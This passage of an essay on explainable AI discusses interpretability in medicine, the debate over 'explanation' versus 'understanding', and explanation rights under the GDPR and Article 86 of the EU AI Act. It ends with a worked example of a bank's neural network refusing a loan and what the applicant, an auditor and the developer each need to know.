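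One reply is that hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can interpret directly, which she argues can sometimes be just as accurate as opaque ones. She distrusts separate explanations of opaque models, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends approximate explanations because they can still improve the joint accuracy of doctors and AI. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reverse London's charge. They argue that patients benefit from a program only if doctors interpret its outputs well, so a preference for accurate but opaque programs could itself be the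 lethal prejudice.

London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others, and this was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Despite this accuracy, a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in great danger. London answers that the network correctly predicted deaths under standard care, but nobody had validated it for deciding who needed that care.

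He is right, but the hospital could not have discovered the danger from the accuracy figures. Someone had to notice what the network had learned about asthma and ask what would happen without intensive care. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote likewise regards opacity as a problem in medicine when it prevents people from ensuring that a model will work in new settings, or prevents doctors from making good decisions with it. London's argument therefore works best for narrow tasks that researchers can test under the conditions of actual use. It has less force when a person wants to contest a decision about herself, because she can't tell from a low overall error rate whether that decision was wrong.

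### "Explanation" or "understanding"?

Páez, who denies that the classic models apply to neural networks, proposes replacing "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". Researchers offer rule sets, decision trees and typical examples as explanations, but they have no agreed definition that covers them all, and Páez doubts that anyone will find one. He would accept any of these methods if it gave users understanding, whether or not we call it an explanation.

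He thinks people understand a machine-learning system if they can use it successfully, for example to fix, improve, profit from or even game it, so no single test of understanding suits every user.

Erasmus and colleagues want to keep both words and use them for different things. They think many calls for explainable AI are really requests to make existing explanations understandable. In practice, the two proposals would often lead to the same result. Under either one, a hospital could answer a patient's question using a simpler model instead of listing millions of weights.

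The two proposals differ more when the simpler model is wrong. Erasmus and colleagues hold that an interpretation always has a fuller explanation behind it, which it can be checked against. Páez allows a false model that is "true enough" for the user's purpose. A crude rule of thumb might be enough for someone who wants to game a credit-scoring program, but it could mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. If success means correctly answering the what-if questions that matter to the user, the two proposals are nearly the same, because someone can check many of those answers by running the network.

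Distinguishing "explanation" from "understanding" still has one practical advantage. If nobody yet understands a network's output, Erasmus and colleagues can say that its computational trace is an explanation worth preserving for later investigators. Páez could also recommend preserving the trace, but only as material from which someone might gain understanding.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her that it had given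 certain data about her "equal weighting". The information she received contradicted the refusal by suggesting that her credit was very good.

The CJEU held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A computational trace provides something very close to the latter. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

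The ruling requires an explanation to be both true and understandable to its audience. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about some other procedure, and the formula is not enough because the person concerned can't readily follow it. Erasmus and colleagues could still call the formula an explanation, since the judges were deciding what the law entitles her to receive, not what an explanation is.

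The ruling also allows for deeper explanations. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, so they need to know what the decision depended on. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This answers a what-if question, but it needn't cover how the agency developed its method, and the law does not require her to find the answer satisfying.

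The EU's AI Act adds another right, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). People can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it made using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the decision's main elements. The right applies to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

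Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR already covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 is most useful when a person makes the final decision with an AI's help. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the GDPR can also cover a credit agency's score if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

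It is less certain when people can start to use the right in Article 86. Its original date of application was 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The Digital Omnibus, a later law, postponed obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On this reading, the right has applied since August 2026. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027.

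Like the GDPR, Article 86 puts clarity for the affected person first. It seems to ask for limited depth, since it requires only the main elements of a decision, though BEUC, a European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must let people challenge decisions effectively. Neither right applies to a loan officer who decides without any program, so the law does treat AI differently. But the explanations it requires are much closer to the reasons that Zerilli and colleagues recommend than to an account of a network's inner workings.

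### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan to a woman who earns €2,500 a month and pays €700 a month on existing debts. Her record says that she has lived at her address for five months. The bank fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour for similar applicants, with money in euros per month:

> score = 400 + 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt payments + 2 × months at address

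The bank lends to applicants who score at least 550. Her score is 400 + 250 − 140 + 10 = 520. According to the formula, she would have got the loan if she had earned €300 more, paid €150 less on her debts or lived at her address for 15 months longer.

The applicant needs these comparisons more than the network's weights, but they have to be true of the network. If the bank runs the network with her debt payments reduced to €550 and the network still refuses the loan, the formula has given a wrong answer. She might spend months paying off debt and be refused again. The bank can avoid this by testing each comparison on the network before it writes to her, and it should warn her if it expects to change the network soon.

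The bank's choice of comparisons also matters. Suppose she has lived at her address for five years, but an employee recorded this as five months. A letter that mentioned only her debts could be true and easy to understand, but it would not help her find the mistake. She needs to see the data that affected the decision, including data about things she can't change, so that she can correct the record and ask for a new decision.

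The bank's auditor needs to know how the network treats many applicants, and whether the letters describe it truthfully. She can use technical records that would be useless to the applicant. Suppose she takes 1,000 refused applications from recent immigrants and 1,000 from other people, changes the time at address to five years in all of them, and runs the network again. It now approves 300 of the first group and 60 of the second. Time at an address therefore accounts for many more refusals among the recent immigrants than among the others.

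The auditor still doesn't know whether the bank has a good reason to use this factor. To find out, she needs evidence about whether people who have moved recently are less likely to repay than otherwise similar borrowers. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and the auditor needs both. The bank's own records may not settle whether recent movers are less likely to repay, because they can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

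The model's developer needs to know why the network came to rely on addresses and how to change it. Perhaps an old database recorded missing addresses as zero months, and most of those records came from a year when unusually many borrowers defaulted. The developer can correct the records, retrain the network and see whether short stays still count so heavily against applicants. If they no longer do, the faulty records explain the reliance. Neither the formula nor the complete trace of one refusal could answer this, because neither includes the training data.
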